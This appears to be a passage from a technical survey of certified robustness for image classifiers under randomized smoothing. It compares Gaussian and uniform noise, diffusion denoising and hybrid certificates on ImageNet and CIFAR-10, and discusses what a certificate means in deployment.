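The diffusion model and the classifier that follows it are both large. For ImageNet, the diffusion model has 552 million parameters, and the classifier, BEiT, has 305 million and a clean accuracy of 88.6%. For CIFAR-10, the diffusion model has 50 million parameters, and the classifier, a vision transformer (ViT), has 87 million. The ViT was pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a much larger dataset. Fine-tuning the classifier raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 2.5 to 3.4 percentage points.

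On ImageNet the gain over Cohen and colleagues is 22 points at radius 0.5 but only one point at radius 3. Clean accuracy at σ = 1 rose from 44% to 60%, so recognition under heavy noise did improve. But certifying a radius of 3 at this noise level requires a vote share above 0.9986. Carlini and colleagues drew 10,000 samples per image, so at the usual failure probability of 0.001, at most three samples can be classified outside the top class. The diffusion pipeline classifies many more images correctly, but few of them that consistently.

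### The results side by side

The table gives certified accuracies in percent, each for the best noise level at that radius. "Extra data" means images from outside the benchmark's training set.

| Dataset and method | Network | Extra data | Norm and noise | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 | r = 2 | r = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ordinary training (2019) | ResNet-50 | no | L2, Gaussian | 49 | 37 | 29 | 19 | 12 |
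| ImageNet, SmoothAdv (2019) | ResNet-50 | no | L2, Gaussian | 56 | 43 | 37 | 27 | 20 |
| ImageNet, diffusion denoising (2022) | Diffusion model and BEiT | yes | L2, Gaussian | 71.1 | 54.3 | 38.1 | 29.5 | 13.1 |
| ImageNet, split network (2024) | ResNet-50 | no | L2, Gaussian after first layer | – | 43.2 | 38.6 | 31.2 | 23.9 |
| ImageNet, ordinary training (2020) | ResNet-50 | no | L1, uniform | 55 | 49 | 46 | 42 | 33 |
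| ImageNet, stability training (2020) | ResNet-50 | no | L1, uniform | 60 | 55 | 51 | 48 | 43 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training (2019) | ResNet-110 | no | L2, Gaussian | 43 | 22 | – | – | – |
| CIFAR-10, SmoothAdv (2019) | ResNet-110 | yes | L2, Gaussian | 63.4 | 39.6 | – | – | – |
| CIFAR-10, diffusion denoising with fine-tuning (2022) | Diffusion model and ViT | yes | L2, Gaussian | 65.5 | 35.5 | – | – | – |
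| CIFAR-10, split network (2024) | ResNet-110 | no | L2, Gaussian after first layer | 63.2 | 43.2 | – | – | – |
| CIFAR-10, stability and pre-training (2020) | Wide ResNet | yes | L1, uniform | 74 | 62 | 55 | 48 | 40 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training (2021) | Wide ResNet | no | L1, DSSN | 72.3 | 63.1 | 56.2 | 51.3 | 42.7 |

The L1 estimates from Lin and colleagues (2026) are higher than all of these, but the table omits them because the radii are not proven for the network itself.

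### Where Gaussian models lead in L1

Every Gaussian row in the table also gives a lower bound on certified accuracy in L1. On ImageNet at radius 0.5, diffusion denoising certifies 71.1% of images, 11 points more than the best uniform-noise model. At radius 1 the two differ by 0.7 points, which is well within the sampling error of tests on 1,000 and 500 images. At radius 1.5, uniform noise is 12 points ahead of the best Gaussian result in the table. The L1 methods therefore overtake the Gaussian ones at a radius of about 1. Deterministic splitting noise may overtake them at a slightly smaller radius, because its ImageNet curves in Levine and Feizi lie above those for uniform noise.

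On CIFAR-10, the L1 methods lead by 8.5 points at radius 0.5 and by about 20 points at radius 1. Gaussian methods could lead only at smaller radii, and the published figures don't show whether they do. Diffusion denoising with Gaussian noise certifies 79.3% at radius 0.25. The uniform-noise model that certifies 70.5% at radius 0.5 has a clean accuracy of 84.0%, so its certified accuracy at radius 0.25 is between those two values.

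Gaussian certificates cover more in L1 if attacked images must keep their colour values between 0 and 1. An L2 radius R of at least 1 then covers every valid change of L1 size below R². The best ImageNet results become:

| L1 radius, valid images only | Gaussian noise | Uniform noise, stability training |
|---|---|---|
| 2.25 | 39.8% | 45% to 48% |
| 4 | 31.2% | 39% |
| 9 | 23.9% | 0% |

The 39.8% is for DRT, an ensemble method in Zhong and Tandon's comparison. The other two Gaussian figures are Zhong and Tandon's own. Uniform noise still leads at radius 4. At radius 9 it certifies nothing at the noise levels tested, because even a unanimous vote at σ = 3.5 certifies a prediction against at most eight complete changes of a colour value. Gaussian models therefore lead again at some L1 radius between 4 and 9, unless wider uniform noise works.

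### The noise and the network

The uniform-noise networks date from 2020 and learned from ImageNet alone, whereas the diffusion pipeline uses much larger models and more data. Comparing each of them with the Gaussian networks of Cohen and colleagues gives a rough separation of the two effects. The table shows the gain in percentage points on ImageNet:

| Change from Gaussian noise with ordinary training | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 | r = 2 | r = 3 |
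|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform noise, same network type | 6 | 12 | 17 | 23 | 21 |
| Diffusion denoising and a stronger classifier, same noise type | 22 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 1 |

Gaussian noise leads at radius 0.5 because its results use stronger models, and the choice of noise matters more from radius 1.5 on. The gain from uniform noise comes partly from its wider range of noise levels, up to σ = 3.5, while the Gaussian results use only 0.25, 0.5 and 1. One could also run the diffusion pipeline at higher noise levels, which Carlini and colleagues point out requires no new denoiser.

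Nandi, Addepalli and colleagues (2023) made a more closely matched comparison in *Certified Adversarial Robustness Within Multiple Perturbation Bounds*. They trained a ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10 with each kind of noise and measured the average certified radius (ACR), which is the mean radius over all test images, with misclassified images counted as zero. The ACR equals the area under the certified accuracy curve.

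| Noise | σ | Clean accuracy | ACR in L1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.25 | 76.4% | 0.430 |
| Uniform | 0.25 | 86.4% | 0.331 |
| Uniform | 1.00 | 75.2% | 0.967 |

At equal σ, Gaussian noise appears better, because uniform noise with σ = 0.25 cannot certify any radius above 0.433, while about 40% of the images have a Gaussian radius of at least 0.5. But the uniform-noise model is 10 points more accurate on clean images, and adding more noise would trade some of that accuracy for larger radii. At nearly equal clean accuracy, uniform noise gives more than twice the average L1 radius that Gaussian noise does. Nandi and colleagues therefore argue that comparisons should fix the clean accuracy and set the noise level separately for each method.

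### A diffusion denoiser for L1 noise

Combining a strong denoiser with uniform or splitting noise might extend the lead of the L1 results to small radii. The certificates would remain valid because they hold for any base classifier. Accuracy would be harder to achieve, because diffusion models learn to remove Gaussian noise. At high noise levels, uniform and splitting noise leave no information about most colour values, so the denoiser would have to reconstruct most of the image from scattered comparisons between colour values and random thresholds. It would probably need training on that task.

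The denoisers that Levine and Feizi tried on L1 noise followed *Denoised Smoothing*, so their results provide little evidence about how well a large diffusion model could do.

Single-step denoising would suit deterministic splitting noise particularly well because it adds no new randomness. The same noisy image therefore always receives the same vote, which the exact count requires. The 3,091 runs for σ = 3.5 would take about four seconds per image at the speed Carlini and colleagues report for their CIFAR-10 pipeline.

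### One model for both norms

A Gaussian model has certificates with equal radii in L1 and L2. A model with uniform or splitting noise has almost no certified protection in L2. At σ = 3.5, the model's largest L1 radius of 6.06 guarantees an L2 radius of 0.15 for image files.

Nandi and colleagues certify one network twice, once with Gaussian noise and once with uniform noise. If both votes produce the same class, their hybrid classifier returns that class and certifies the larger of the two radii in each norm. If only one vote has a proven majority, the classifier returns the class and radii from that vote. If the votes produce different classes, it abstains.

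The larger radius is a weaker guarantee than an ordinary certificate. Suppose the uniform vote certifies an L1 radius of 0.8 and the Gaussian vote only 0.3. An attack of size 0.6 may change the Gaussian class, and the hybrid then abstains, although it had certified its answer up to 0.8. Just below 0.8, the uniform majority may be too narrow for sampling to confirm, in which case the hybrid uses only the Gaussian vote and returns the new Gaussian class. Both smoothed classifiers provably keep their class only within the smaller radius.

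The network has to work under both Gaussian and uniform noise, so Nandi and colleagues train it on the sum of the two, which they call normal-uniform noise. The uniform part has √3/2 times the standard deviation of the Gaussian part. Extreme values are rarer in this sum than in Gaussian noise of the same variance, and they argue that this makes training more stable. Under Gaussian certification at σ = 0.5, a network trained this way had an average L2 radius of 0.560, compared with 0.526 for one trained with Gaussian noise of the same total variance.

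A penalty for different outputs under the summed noise and under each of its parts had a larger effect. In one setting it raised the average L2 radius from 0.570 to 0.742 and lowered clean accuracy by 2.5 points. An existing method for Gaussian noise, consistency regularization, achieves nearly the same by penalizing differences between noisy copies of an image. At a clean accuracy of about 75% on CIFAR-10, the results were:

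| Method | ACR in L1 | ACR in L2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise, ordinary training | 0.455 | 0.455 |
| Gaussian noise, consistency regularization | 0.545 | 0.545 |
| Hybrid of Gaussian and uniform noise | 0.577 | 0.556 |
| Uniform noise only | 0.967 | 0.017 |

The last L2 figure is the L1 figure divided by √3,072. The hybrid improves slightly on the best Gaussian method in both norms, but its average L1 radius is 40% smaller than that of uniform noise alone. At a clean accuracy of about 71%, however, it reaches 0.637 in L2, below the 0.648 of consistency regularization. These tests used only CIFAR-10, so the hybrid's performance on larger images is unknown.

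### What a certificate tells a deployed system

In a benchmark, the certified image is the clean original, but a deployed system may receive an image that someone has already altered. Because altered images can be certified too, Cullen and colleagues conclude that only the absence of a certificate gives a user reliable information to act on.

This conclusion is slightly too strong, because distance is symmetric. If the received image has a certified radius of 4, every image within L1 distance 4 receives the same class. That includes the original, provided the attacker's change was smaller than 4. The certificate therefore guarantees that tampering below this size has not changed the prediction, but not that the attacker kept to the limit or that the prediction was correct.

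Attackers can choose another measure of change. A system with an L1 certificate of radius 4 on ImageNet has no guarantee against an L2 attack of size 0.2, even if each pixel changes very little. Certificates for changes to the input also don't cover model theft or backdoors planted during training. Cullen and colleagues warn that a company may neglect other protections because it believes its model is "certified", which they call security theatre.

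They add that published radii can help attackers by showing where no successful attack exists, and they recommend revealing certificates only to trusted users. Keeping the radii secret does little against an attacker who has the base classifier and can compute them directly, but it is more useful for services that return only a prediction.

A radius is also hard to interpret without knowing the data. An L2 ball of radius 2 may contain many real images of other classes in one application and none in another. Cullen and colleagues ask for tests on data closer to real uses, and for comparisons that report computing time, memory and how much of the work can run in parallel.

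Low certified accuracy does not prove that attacks will succeed. Delattre and colleagues attacked a CIFAR-10 network with L2 perturbations and found that its accuracy under attack was higher than its certified accuracy under Gaussian smoothing. They attribute part of the gap to the base network's smoothness near each image, which the standard certificate ignores. For a ResNet-110 trained with noise of σ = 1, they estimated that, near an image, the output changes by at most about 3.8 times the distance the input moves. Multiplying the corresponding limits for each layer gives a bound of about 130 billion. The estimate would give larger radii, but it comes from a search that may miss the steepest direction, so it can't support a proof. They also say that their attack probably overstates the network's robustness, because a stronger test would target the smoothed classifier itself.

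Cullen and colleagues consider the objection that even a limited guarantee is better than none. They accept that certificates can improve security but think the word "guarantee" will mislead people who do not know its conditions. Their argument concerns how vendors describe certificates and does not dispute the proofs. An accurate description of an L1 certificate would give the norm, the radius and the chance of error. For deterministic splitting noise, it would add that the guarantee covers only quantized images.
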